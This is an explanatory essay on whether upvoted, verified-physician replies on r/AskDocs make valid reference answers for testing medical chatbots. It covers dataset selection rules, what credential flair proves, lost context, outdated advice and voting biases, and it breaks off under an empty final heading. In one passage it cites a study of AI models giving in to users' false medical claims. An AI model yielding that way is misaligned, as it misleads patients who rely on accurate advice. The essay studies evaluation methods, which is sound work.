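# Are highly upvoted online expert answers a valid ground truth for judging the medical accuracy of AI responses?

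## How does a forum reply become the reference answer in a test of medical AI?

Many people now put medical questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more. Researchers want to know how often the advice is accurate. Multiple-choice exam questions are easy to mark because one option is correct, but a person who writes three paragraphs about a rash wants a written answer, and there are many acceptable ways to write one. Researchers therefore often take a question that a doctor has already answered, give it to the model, and check whether the two answers agree. Public forums hold thousands of such questions and answers, and r/AskDocs, a section of the discussion site Reddit, appears repeatedly in this research.

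### The forum

r/AskDocs is a Reddit board, or subreddit, run by volunteer moderators, where members of the public describe a medical problem and volunteers reply. It had about 474,000 members, according to *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). Under the forum's rules, posters should include a short patient profile with their question. *MedRedQA for Medical Consumer Question Answering* (Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a 32-year-old woman who had had traveller's diarrhoea for seven days and could not get to a doctor. She listed her height, weight, race, location and the drug she took for stomach acid, and said she had no other conditions. The person who replied said her case sounded mild and that she could try loperamide or Pepto Bismol. They recommended medicine if she had pain,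 bloody stools or continued fever, and linked to some guidelines.

Anyone may reply to a post. If a user claims to be a health professional, the moderators check the credential and then put a label such as "Physician" or "Registered Nurse", called verified flair, beside the username. The flair confirms the user's profession but not the accuracy of their replies.

Readers can vote each reply up or down, and they need no credentials to do so. Each user has one vote per reply and can change it later. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In an example from *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, a reply with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. A new reply starts with a score of 1.

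### Reference answers and how tests use them

A reference answer is the answer that a test treats as correct. The ground truth is the answer that is actually correct, in this case what the woman with diarrhoea ought to do. People who use a test assume that the two match, and researchers often use the terms interchangeably, but a reference answer can be wrong. Whether forum replies are good enough to be reference answers depends on whether they match the ground truth.

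Reference-based grading scores a response by how closely it agrees with a reference answer. In its older form, software compares the two texts. Nguyen and colleagues used Rouge-1, which measures how many words two texts share, and MoverScore, which is designed to capture similarity of meaning as well. Many recent tests instead use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the response and the reference answer and gives a score based on written instructions.

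Those instructions determine how closely a response must match the reference answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to a user's false medical claims, has a judge compare each response with a "ground truth answer" and mark it correct if it conveys the same medical information, whatever its length or phrasing. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test, is less strict about detail. Its grading scale treats the reference answer as guidance, and a response can get full marks for completeness even if it omits parts of the reference that the question does not need.

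Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *THREADMED-QA*, set a much stricter standard for a test built from r/AskDocs conversations. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gives 1 point only if all of these hold:

- the core explanation agrees with the physician's
- the recommended next steps match what the physician intended
- every warning sign the physician mentioned is there
- the level of urgency is the same
- the response introduces no factual error.

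A response with exactly one gap, such as a missing warning sign, gets half a point. A response gets zero if it contains a factual error that could harm the patient, is dangerously less urgent than the physician's reply, or is dangerously over-urgent and leads the patient to emergency care. In the diarrhoea case, the physician's few sentences set the standard for a good answer. A model that suggested the same two remedies but never mentioned bloody stools would probably get half a point, and one that sent the woman to an emergency department might well get zero.

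A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a grader checks a response against. It can be used without a reference answer. Munnangi and Savage call their judge's instructions a rubric, but most of their criteria refer to what the physician wrote, so the method is still reference-based grading.

Researchers can also use the forum's questions and ignore its replies. For one experiment, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) sampled 30 r/AskDocs posts, collected answers from three models, and had five licensed physicians rate each answer on criteria including accuracy and potential harm, without comparing it to a reference answer. With several raters on each item, researchers can also report inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same item the same verdict. The drawback is that physicians have to rate every new model's answers, whereas a reference answer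 can be reused with almost no extra work.

### Building MedRedQA

MedRedQA is the largest of these r/AskDocs question-and-answer sets. Nguyen and colleagues at the Australian National University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, started with all of the roughly 600,000 posts and 1.7 million comments made on the forum between 10 July 2013 and 2 April 2022. They report that only a third of the posts had drawn a comment and that verified professionals had written a fifth of the responses.

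They then excluded posts that moderators had removed, posts by banned users and bots, posts of fewer than five words, and posts with images. For privacy, they also excluded posts whose authors had since deleted the post or their account. They applied the same filters to the comments, and kept only those that were written by a verified physician and scored higher than 1. They reasoned that a score above the starting value shows that at least one other user agrees. If several comments on a post remained, they used the one with the highest score as the answer.

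This left 51,000 question-answer pairs, or roughly one for every twelve posts. Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the pairs to training models and 10% each to validation and testing.

The score threshold is low. A reply passes with a score of 2, which it can reach with one upvote from another user and no downvotes, or with ten upvotes from other users and nine downvotes. The procedure also keeps only one answer per question, so if a second physician disagreed further down the page, the dataset leaves that out.

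The physician filter may also have been looser than described. One of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained kept opening its answers with "I'm not a doctor". They note that the phrase appears in the training answers because "medical experts are not all doctors". That is hard to reconcile with a rule that admits only verified physicians, so perhaps some nurses or other professionals got through.

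Nguyen and colleagues relied on the forum score as the measure of quality, describing the answers as ones "whose quality has been assessed via crowdsourcing". They say in their limitations section that they "did not have direct annotation over the dataset", so no one on the project judged the answers themselves. They concede that undesirable answers may remain, but they assume that curt replies are unlikely to attract many votes, and they include only replies by experts. That assumption concerns manner rather than accuracy, and they make no similar one about replies that are polite, detailed and wrong. They did annotate by hand a random 10% of the abstracts of medical articles that commenters had linked to. They also credit the forum with effective verification and strong moderation, though they allow that moderation may have slipped when posts surged during the pandemic.

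All of this is disclosed, and it may not matter much for training a model, since training tolerates a fair amount of noise. Nguyen and colleagues call their labels "weak supervision", meaning a cheap, indirect substitute for expert labelling. But the same replies also serve as the standard in testing. Nguyen and colleagues count it against one model that it told a user some aspect of their health was abnormal when the physician had suggested it was normal. They report no separate check of whether the model or the physician was right.

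MedRedQA is still in use. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tests whether models answer better when software first looks up biomedical documents for them, and it uses 1,000 MedRedQA questions as one of its test sets. It describes the dataset's answers as coming "from verified doctors only".

### Other ways of picking the reply

Researchers who use the same forum choose replies by quite different rules, and most do not consider votes.

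To collect whole conversations, Munnangi and Savage started with about 1.8 million posts from between January 2015 and June 2023 and kept threads in which the original poster talked only with verified professionals and asked at least two follow-up questions. When a post had several branches of discussion, they picked the one whose first physician answer shared the most words with the post, relative to the length of the two texts. This rule favours replies that stay on topic, whether or not they are correct. After dropping threads with unanswered questions, they had 2,437 conversations containing 8,204 questions.

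On the *ThreadMed-QA* dataset card, where other researchers request the data, the maintainers list as a known bias that the retained responses are those the community upvoted, "not necessarily the medically optimal answer". The selection procedure in the paper doesn't mention upvotes, so it is unclear whether they played a part. The maintainers also warn that the dataset "is not a source of clinical ground truth", but Munnangi and Savage call these same replies "ground truth" when they describe how their judge scores a model.

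Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, assembled a smaller set called AskDocsAI. They searched posts from the end of 2015 to the end of 2022 for replies by users with any of 113 professional labels. Where several physicians had replied, they took either the earliest reply or the most prominently marked one, for instance from a verified specialist or a moderator. They then selected 300 exchanges for clarity, comprehensiveness and variety of topic, and used the physicians' replies as a "gold standard". A language model rewrote each reply in a longer and friendlier form, and one of their tests was whether the original reply supported the claims in the rewritten version. They considered selecting replies by votes but decided against it, because votes can introduce a bias "toward popular but not necessarily more informative content". The other team had treated vote scores from the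 same forum as an assessment of quality.

Ayers and colleagues drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022 and kept the physician's reply in each as a "benchmark response", using the first reply if the physician had replied more than once. The word "benchmark" is a bit misleading, because the physician's reply was itself being rated and the design didn't require it to be correct. Health professionals read it side by side with a chatbot's response, without being told which was which, and rated both.

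In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) also used votes to select replies, with a rule close to MedRedQA's. On 3 June 2025, they collected the 50 most recent health questions on r/AskDocs, each with the most upvoted reply from a user labelled "Physician". But they state that they included the replies as examples of what the public can find, not as benchmarks of physician performance, and they had medical practitioners rate the replies on the same scales as the chatbots' answers. They also state that they did not independently verify the writers' credentials.

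| Researchers | Posts from | Reply they kept | Do votes decide? | What the reply was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, MedRedQA | 2013–2022 | Highest vote score among physicians' replies scoring above 1 | Yes | Reference answer |
| Munnangi and Savage, ThReadMed-QA | 2015–2023 | Branch whose first physician answer shares most words with the post | Not in the published procedure | Reference answer |
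| Huang and colleagues, AskDocsAI | 2015–2022 | Earliest or most prominently marked physician reply | No, on purpose | Reference for checking claims |
| Ayers and colleagues | October 2022 | First physician reply, in a random sample of exchanges | No | Competitor in a blind comparison |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | June 2025 | Most upvoted reply labelled "Physician" | Yes | Example for rating, expressly not a benchmark |

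Of the datasets that use forum replies as reference answers, only MedRedQA has a published rule that relies on votes, and votes may affect the choice of reply less than the rule suggests. In the sample that Ayers and colleagues drew, 182 of the 195 questions had only one response from a physician. If that sample is typical (it covers one month out of many years), the highest-scoring physician reply is nearly always also the earliest, because it is the only one. Votes would then matter mostly through the requirement of a score above 1, which removes replies that nobody else endorsed.

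### Why researchers use forum replies

The best argument for using these data is that the questions are realistic. Nguyen and colleagues complain that earlier datasets often assume a patient asks one short, closed question, take their answers from articles that patients struggle to read, and are too small to train current models. Munnangi and Savage make a similar point about tests built on licensing exams. Real patients leave things out, mention the important detail late, and build mistaken beliefs into the question. Posts on r/AskDocs do all of this, and they also contain spelling errors and often a medical history. It's hard to see how anyone could invent 51,000 convincing posts like these.

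Most of the people answering are qualified, and they write for the person who asked. Nguyen and colleagues compared the vocabulary of experts and laypeople against a standard list of medical terms and found that 35% of the experts' words were medical, compared with 36% of the laypeople's. They take this as a sign that the experts mostly avoid jargon.

Forum replies also have practical advantages. Ayers and colleagues could not have put patients' messages from a hospital system into the chatbot they tested without breaking American health privacy rules. Removing the identifying details might have changed the questions enough to change the chatbot's answers. Public posts avoided both problems and let other researchers check the work. They also saved labor. At five minutes each, physicians would need 4,250 hours to write 51,000 answers, and the forum's volunteers had already written theirs for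 free.

The age of the replies is another advantage, because the great majority were written before a physician could have had ChatGPT draft them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The MedRedQA posts stop in April of that year, and Ayers and colleagues took theirs from October. AskDocsAI runs about four weeks past the release and ThReadMed-QA about six months. When a test uses replies from 2025, as in the set that Cornelisse and colleagues collected, a chatbot may have written the reference answers. The drawback of old public text is contamination, which means that the test questions or their reference answers may be in the training data of the model under test.

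### What has to be true

Suppose a model scores 60% for agreement with physicians' replies on r/AskDocs. Treating that score as a measure of medical accuracy requires all of the following assumptions, though the one about votes applies only if votes were used to select the replies.

1. **The writer is competent on this question.** The label "Physician" can belong to a surgeon or a psychiatrist, and a reply about traveller's diarrhoea counts the same from either.
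2. **The writer had enough information.** The person who answered the woman abroad had her typed account and nothing else. There was no examination and no test result.
3. **The reply was right.** Her case really was mild, and the two remedies were suitable for her.
4. **The reply is still right.** A model tested in 2026 may face a reference answer from 2013.
5. **The reply left out nothing that matters.** A grader looks for what the physician wrote. If the physician skipped a warning sign because it seemed obvious, or because it was late and the reply was free, the test doesn't ask the model for it either.
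6. **Votes favour accuracy.** When two physicians answer the same post, the higher-scoring reply has to be the more accurate one more often than not, and a reply that never rises above 1 has to be a worse bet than one that does.
7. **Agreement with the reply measures accuracy.** Responses that match the reply have to be more accurate than responses that depart from it, including where a question has more than one sound answer, and the software or LLM judge has to be able to tell a match from a departure.

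## What does a verified badge guarantee about an answer?

Verified flair is most relevant to the first assumption, that the writer is competent to answer the question, but it supports that assumption less strongly than the word "verified" suggests.

### The credential check

In January 2020, r/AskDocs moderators accepted a "medical ID, diploma, or other forms of verification" as proof of a credential, according to *Examining Peer-to-Peer and Patient-Provider Interactions on a Social Media Community* (Nobles, Leas and colleagues, 2020). Nobles, Leas and colleagues consider this less strict than the checks on commercial ask-a-doctor sites and note that nobody keeps rechecking credentials. On r/medical_advice, professionals upload a photo of an employment badge next to their handwritten username, according to *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*. Jessica Calef, Reddit's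 director of health, told a conference panel that clinicians who deal with patients on the site typically have to give moderators their medical license and lose their place in the group if it is invalid, according to Fierce Healthcare's *SXSW26* (2026).

These documents prove different things. A diploma shows that somebody finished their training, possibly decades ago. An employment badge shows that a hospital or clinic employs them, and a valid license shows that a regulator allowed them to practice when the license was checked. All three are evidence about the person, but once moderators have granted the flair, it appears beside every reply that person writes, including hurried ones and ones outside their field.

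Flair also covers far more than physicians. Nguyen and colleagues counted 71 occupations among the medical experts on r/AskDocs. Users describe their own expertise, so some of that variety is only in the wording (a dermatologist may appear as "dermatologist" or "physician"), but much of it reflects real differences in occupation. On r/medical_advice, nurses wrote 54% of the professionals' comments, physicians 20% and students 12%. Munnangi and Savage refer to physicians' responses throughout their paper, yet in their dataset card they give "Registered Nurse" as an example of the flair in the data and warn that occasional impostors may have been included. A nurse may well know more than a surgeon about dressing a wound, but a score on such a dataset doesn't strictly measure agreement with physicians.

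A bigger gap is that the badge doesn't guarantee a relevant specialty. A poster can't choose who answers, and the flair often doesn't show what kind of physician did. Cornelisse and colleagues had no information on the specialty or clinical experience of the people whose replies they collected. Volunteers can choose their questions, though. Nobles and colleagues estimate that a post had an 11% chance of getting a physician's reply, so a cardiologist who knows little about rashes could easily leave them to someone else. Most physicians can also handle many of the most common topics, such as colds and sprains. A mismatch between specialty and question probably matters most for unusual questions, where other readers are least likely to notice a mistake.

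### Writing without an examination

A physician on the forum sees what the poster typed and any photo or link. They can't examine the poster, open their medical records or order a test. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also work for free, because the moderators forbid payment for answers.

The physicians' replies are short. In the conversations that Munnangi and Savage used for testing, physicians averaged 62 words per reply, while the five models' averages ranged from 227 to 386.

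Physicians on Reddit follow up inconsistently. In Munnangi and Savage's full collection of 9,741 conversations, 41.9% of the patients' 37,191 questions have no physician's answer. That figure overstates how often physicians leave real questions unanswered, because the count includes other things patients wrote, such as an unanswered thank-you note in the sample conversation on the dataset card. Still, unlike a physician in a clinic, who can arrange to see the patient again, a physician on Reddit finds out whether the advice was right only if the poster comes back to say so.

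An invented case shows how a sensible reply can make a poor reference answer. A 52-year-old woman posts on a Saturday that she started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, three weeks ago and has had a dry cough for the past two weeks. She asks whether the drug is causing it and whether she should stop. A physician replies that it could well be the lisinopril, but that she shouldn't stop it on her own and should see her doctor on Monday.

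This is a good forum reply. Dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril. The physician can't measure her blood pressure, doesn't know why her doctor chose that drug and can't prescribe another. Her own doctor can do all of this in two days. Nguyen and colleagues counted frequent phrases on the forum and found that "see a doctor" is also the most common advice from both professionals and laypeople.

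It has several faults as a reference answer. It doesn't mention that other blood pressure drugs rarely cause a cough, or that swelling of the lips, tongue or throat while taking lisinopril is an emergency, so a model that leaves out the swelling loses no marks under Munnangi and Savage's grading. A model that suggested calling a pharmacist today, or booking an appointment within two weeks, might lose marks because its urgency differs from the physician's, though either would be defensible. No model could work out that "Monday" meant in two days unless the woman mentioned that it was Saturday.

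### What the physician saw and the model doesn't

Sometimes the physician had more information than the dataset preserves. Skin problems were the most common topic in the posts that Nobles and colleagues studied, and people often attached a photo. Someone might ask "what is this?" and the physician, seeing the photo, might name a fungal infection. No model can answer that question without the photo, but the test still counts it as a failure.

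When Nguyen and colleagues built MedRedQA, they removed posts with images and deleted links from the rest. Sambara and colleagues used the dataset to build a test of how models handle patients' false assumptions, and they still flagged 10,771 of its 50,991 question-answer pairs, about a fifth, for wording that suggests an image. Another 3,806 had markers such as "edit:" or "update". A poster can rewrite a question after a physician has answered it, and the dataset has no timestamps to show which version the physician read. Together with filters for very short texts and privacy-related content, these checks removed 17,901 pairs, or 35% of the dataset.

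The image count is probably too high. The search terms include "picture", "attached" and "bmp", which is an image format but also the usual abbreviation for the basic metabolic panel, a routine blood test that patients on a medical forum often mention. Sambara and colleagues say they verified the filtering manually, but not how many matches they checked. Discarding too much made sense for their purposes, but the 35% shouldn't be read as the share of MedRedQA that is broken.

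Details that posters gave elsewhere on the page are harder to detect. For example, a poster may answer a question about their medication in a comment, which a physician reads before replying. MedRedQA keeps only the original post and the physician's reply. Sambara and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of such missing details, such as a physician correcting a belief that the patient never expressed or advising against something the patient never mentioned. Of the 1,415 pairs left after the first round of filtering, they removed 217 (15%) this way. A partly manual clean-up removed another 95. It targeted phrases like "looks like" because they often meant that the physician was looking at a picture.

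That 15% doesn't apply to the whole dataset either. In the 1,415 pairs, the physician seemed to answer a different question from the one asked, and a missing comment makes an answer look that way. The rate is probably lower among ordinary pairs, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Other researchers have dealt with part of the problem. Munnangi and Savage keep the patient's follow-up messages, but only from one branch of each discussion, so anything the patient wrote in another branch is lost. Huang and colleagues marked which of their posts had contained links.

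### Replies that go out of date

Medical advice can change, as it did on daily aspirin for people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel whose recommendations American doctors widely follow, encouraged men aged 45 to 79 to take aspirin if the expected reduction in heart attacks outweighed the risk of bleeding. In April 2022 the panel recommended against starting it at 60 or older.

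Suppose a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure asked r/AskDocs about aspirin in 2014, and a physician told him it was reasonable as long as he had no history of ulcers or bleeding. This matched the guidance at the time. A model that follows the 2022 recommendation would tell him not to start. Because that next step is the opposite of the physician's, the model can't get full marks under Munnangi and Savage's criteria, and it would get zero if the judge mistook the disagreement for a harmful factual error. A model that repeated the 2014 advice would get full marks. MedRedQA ends a few weeks before the panel published its final recommendation, so all its replies about aspirin predate it, though medical opinion had been shifting for several years.

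Missing timestamps make it hard to discard old replies on topics where guidance has changed. Munnangi and Savage removed exact times from their released data to protect privacy, and Sambara and colleagues note that MedRedQA lacks them too. Munnangi and Savage list changing guidance as a limitation. Their data has the most conversations from 2020–2022, when advice about COVID-19 changed particularly fast.

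No one knows how many replies have gone out of date. Most advice from 2013 about sprained ankles is presumably still fine. Outdated replies are probably concentrated in questions about screening, prevention and drug choice.

### Replies drafted with AI

If a physician posts a reply drafted by a chatbot and a researcher later uses it as a reference answer, the test partly measures how much one chatbot agrees with another. The r/AskDocs moderators prohibit AI-generated content, according to Sambara and colleagues, but difficulty enforcing such rules was one of the main themes in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators. The moderators interviewed also defined AI-generated content differently. Some included text that AI had only partly written, which would cover a physician's own notes tidied up by a chatbot.

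The older datasets are almost certainly free of AI-generated text. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) ran a detector on Reddit texts and flagged about 1.3% of those from January to November 2022, which is below the 1.7% of human-written Reddit texts that the detector flags by mistake. The rate rose after ChatGPT's release but stayed lower than on the question site Quora or the blogging site Medium.

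The most relevant evidence on recent replies is *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which compared 26 communities where people ask for information, including r/AskDocs, with 90 hobby communities such as r/knitting. Using two detectors on 223,775 comments, it found no sign that AI-written text had increased more in the informational group than in the hobby group by 2024–25.

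This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't tell us much about physicians on r/AskDocs. The result averages over 26 communities and everyone who comments in them, and it would not show an increase that affected both groups equally. Ibrahim and Zaki also left out texts under 200 characters (around 35 words) because detectors can't score them reliably, and many physicians' replies are that short.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found little machine-generated text across 51 large communities overall, but the share approached 9% in some communities in some months. On r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, it peaked at 6.3% in July 2023. Readers voted on machine-generated comments about as favorably as on human ones, so a high vote score doesn't indicate that a person wrote the reply. The estimates are deliberately conservative and cover only texts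 of at least 250 tokens (word fragments), several times the length of a typical physician's reply.

### Does the flair still raise quality?

The best argument for flair is that it makes a reply much more trustworthy than an ordinary forum comment. Moderators delete pseudoscience, and people who answer regularly under one username have a reputation to protect. r/AskDocs has such regulars. Nobles and colleagues counted 356 physicians who wrote 83,180 comments there between July 2013 and December 2018, an average of about 234 each. A pseudonym shields them from professional embarrassment, but other physicians read the same page and can object.

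Verification and moderation plausibly make the forum better than average, but the evidence is thin. Nguyen and colleagues assert this without measuring it. *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* contrasts the homeopathic remedies that laypeople suggest on r/Dermatology with the evidence-based treatments that volunteer dermatologists offer, but it does so in its introduction, without figures.

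In one example from Nobles and colleagues, someone with an injured nail asked whether it would grow back. A physician said it wouldn't without surgery, and that surgery sometimes makes things worse. A layperson recalled that their own nail had grown back, and thought it had done so immediately. In another example, a poster with a cluster of painful bumps had been diagnosed with a bacterial infection and prescribed antibiotic cream. A physician on the forum said it was shingles, a viral disease, and explained how to care for it. The poster later reported that an in-person second opinion had confirmed shingles.

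The shingles case is the right kind of evidence because someone examined the patient afterwards. But it's only one case, and Nobles and colleagues included it to illustrate what people ask about, not to estimate how often the physicians are right. The nail example shows only that a physician did better than a layperson.

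## Do votes favour the more accurate answer?

Votes can improve a set of reference answers only if accurate replies get more votes than inaccurate ones. Even then, the selection rule limits how much votes can help.

### How much difference votes can make

Voters on r/AskDocs seldom have two physicians' replies to choose between, perhaps because moderators flag questions that already have an answer. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many MedRedQA questions had more than one physician's reply, so the calculation below assumes 6.7%, the share in Ayers and colleagues' sample.

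In a dataset like MedRedQA, it hardly matters whether the highest-scoring physician is the most accurate one, because so few questions have replies from more than one physician. Suppose that each physician's reply has an 80% chance of being right (an invented figure) and that physicians make mistakes independently. On questions with two physician replies, choosing between them at random would leave accuracy at 80%. If voters always put a right reply on top when there was one, accuracy on those questions would rise to 96%, but accuracy across the whole dataset would rise only to about 81%. If voters always preferred the wrong reply, accuracy across the dataset would fall to about 79%.

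The requirement of a score above 1 could matter more. Nobles and colleagues estimated that 11% of posts get a physician's reply, which implies about 66,000 answered questions among the 600,000 posts that Nguyen and colleagues started with. Nguyen and colleagues ended up with 51,000. If the estimate holds for their period, their filters together removed about 23% of the answered questions, so the score threshold removed at most that share. If it accounted for all of the removals, and 70% of the removed replies were right, then about 83% of the remaining replies would be right, compared with 80% of all the replies.

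That would be a worthwhile gain, but it assumes that low-scoring replies are worse, and many of them may have gone unread. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, sampled about 96,000 comments from busy Reddit threads and found that most never received any votes. The patient may also have given the one upvote that a reply needs as thanks.

Votes would matter far more in a dataset that ignored verified flair and took the top reply from anyone. They would also matter more if researchers required a high score, such as 100. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that the posts with the most comments were often emotionally charged, for instance about suicide, or were general threads, such as a compilation of questions about COVID. These threads presumably attract the most votes too, so requiring a high score would select too many of them and too few ordinary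 questions about rashes and coughs.

### Raw scores and Reddit's "best" order

MedRedQA's rule uses raw scores, but Reddit itself orders replies differently by default. Glenski and Weninger describe its "best" order as a ranking by the ratio of upvotes to downvotes, but the formula also takes account of how many votes there are. It treats the votes as a sample and makes a cautious estimate of the share of all potential voters who would upvote the reply. The estimate is the lower bound of what statisticians call the Wilson score interval:

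L = [ p + z²/(2n) − z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

Here n is the number of votes, p is the share that are upvotes, and z determines how cautious the estimate is. Reddit's published code uses a z of about 1.28, which means that if the voters were a random sample, the true share would be above L about nine times in ten.

For a reply with 12 upvotes and no downvotes, p is 1, so the lower bound is n/(n + z²) = 12/13.64 = 0.88. A reply with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes has a higher raw score, 20 against 12, but its lower bound is only 0.54. MedRedQA's rule would select the second reply, while Reddit would show the first one above it.

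| Upvotes (including the automatic one) | Downvotes | Raw score | Share of upvotes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.55 |
| 11 | 9 | 2 | 55% | 0.41 |

The two replies with a score of 2 are equal under MedRedQA's rule, but their lower bounds differ considerably. A single extra upvote with no downvotes even gives a slightly higher lower bound than 60 upvotes with 40 downvotes.

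The lower bound is a fairer summary of opinion, because a raw score also grows with audience size. But it is hard to apply to old Reddit data. Glenski and Weninger report that in July 2014 Reddit replaced its vote totals with a points figure that may not be exact. The imprecision matters for a threshold as low as MedRedQA's, since an error of one point is enough to admit or exclude a reply. Both the lower bound and the raw score describe how readers reacted to an answer, not whether it is accurate.

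### What a reader can check

Suppose a 28-year-old man posts that one of his calves is swollen and sore the day after a long flight. One physician tells him, kindly and at some length, that it is almost certainly a strained muscle. Another replies in one line that it could be a blood clot and that he needs to be seen today. The blunt reply is better because a clot can travel to the lungs and nobody can rule one out from a typed description.

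A reader without medical training can tell which reply is warmer, clearer, funnier or more confident. To judge which is right, they would need to know some medicine or find out what happened to the man, and most people presumably vote before anyone knows. In this case they might well choose correctly, since many people have heard of the link between flights and blood clots. They have much less knowledge to draw on when the question is about an unfamiliar drug or an unusual blood test result.

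Having more voters doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate, and can make it less so. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, trace the theory of crowd wisdom to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries. If jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than one juror. Suppose 11 readers choose independently between two replies, and each has a 60% chance of preferring the more accurate one. The majority will prefer it 75% of the time. But if each reader's chance is 45%, because less accurate replies tend to be a little more reassuring, the majority will prefer the more accurate reply only 37% of the time.

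Some of the voters on r/AskDocs are physicians and nurses, who can recognise a dangerous reply and vote it down. This is the best reason to expect votes to reflect medical accuracy to some extent. But their votes count no more than anyone else's, and a reply's score doesn't show who voted.

Worrall and Oh (2013), in *The place of health information and socio-emotional support*, offer some evidence on what lay readers pay attention to. They took 400 health answers that users had marked as the best for their question on Yahoo! Answers, a site where anyone could answer questions. Forty librarians, 40 nurses and 40 of the site's users each rated ten answers and then commented on them. Twelve nurses mentioned accuracy, but only four users did. The users' most common theme was style, which 15 mentioned. One user advised others to "trust the long lengthy answers", while a nurse complained that the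 confident answers were just as incorrect.

These were open-ended comments, so a user who didn't mention accuracy may still have cared about it. But in trial runs the librarians and nurses spent about three times as long on the ratings as the users did, which suggests that the professionals checked more. The users were also paid with gift cards to read carefully, unlike people who vote on Reddit. Teenagers who rated Yahoo! answers about eating disorders considered helpfulness as important as accuracy, according to preliminary results from OCLC, a library organisation.

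Nguyen and colleagues expected votes to keep most curt replies out of MedRedQA, but their examples suggest that some remained. They quote one expert answer that reads, in full or nearly in full, "The labs are acceptable. No reason to be concerned here." They also say that some physicians' responses dismissed the patient's concerns. A one-line answer that a blood test is normal may still be correct.

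### Early votes, page order and length

Scores also depend on things unrelated to a reply's content, such as who happened to vote first. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor showed this in a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site that works much like Reddit. They randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote. The next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average, according to MIT News. Comments with the extra downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough sympathetic upvotes to cancel them out.

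Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that the extra upvote worked at least partly by changing people's opinions, and reports little evidence that it worked by attracting more generous voters. The effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. None of these topics is close enough to medicine to show whether the effect would appear on r/AskDocs.

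Glenski and Weninger got a different result on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, they randomly gave comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, then recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own vote. A downvote reduced a comment's average final score by 37.4%. An upvote had no significant effect on the average, although some statistical tests detected a shift in the distribution of scores. Votes also had less effect if they came half an hour or an hour after the comment.

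They suspect that downvotes did so much damage because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so one downvote can hide a comment in a large thread. This limit rarely matters on r/AskDocs, where the median post has three comments. A single downvote still matters for MedRedQA because it lowers a new reply's score from 1 to 0, and the reply then needs two upvotes to qualify instead of one.

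Herding, where voters follow earlier votes, can give two equally good replies quite different scores if the first vote is random. That makes a higher score weaker evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't in itself favour wrong answers. Page order and reply length are more worrying because they could consistently help one kind of reply.

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, looked for these effects in votes from 250 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In their regression, the two strongest predictors of whether a voter would choose an answer were its position on the page and its share of the total words across all answers to the question. The writer's reputation, the answer's readability and its number of links mattered little. An answer's total length had a slightly negative effect, so length helped only relative to the other answers.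 Position and word share both mattered more as the number of answers grew.

The regression can't show that readers are careless, since good answers rise to the top of the ranking and a longer answer may be more thorough. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman could separate them because they controlled the order. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the most correct answer to questions about the English language, each with either two or eight answers. Some workers saw the answers in random order without scores. Others saw them with invented scores, sorted from highest to lowest, so this order was also arbitrary.

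With eight answers and invented scores, 68% of choices went to answers in the top half of the list. With two answers, 58% went to the one on top. The score made no significant difference after adjusting for position. But workers who saw two answers without scores tended to choose the lower one.

Real votes showed a similar pattern. Until August 2009, Stack Exchange listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest, and after that it put them in random order. On Stack Overflow, its site for programmers, the older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when it always came first. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman also compared votes by position on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites with choices by position in their experiment. The votes and choices were very similar, especially when there were only two answers, even though the real answers were ranked by genuine votes and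 the experimental ones were in no meaningful order. They conclude that position may explain more of an answer's popularity than quality does.

The same experiment also provides the best evidence in favour of votes. When the researchers averaged over answer positions, workers who saw scores and workers who didn't tended to prefer the same answers, with correlations of 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight. Readers were clearly responding to something in the text, which Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman call quality and define as things like how well an answer addresses the question and how well it is written. Fluent English speakers can usually tell whether an answer about English is correct, but on a medical question the same level of agreement might only mean that people like clear writing.

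### Votes and ratings against expert judgement

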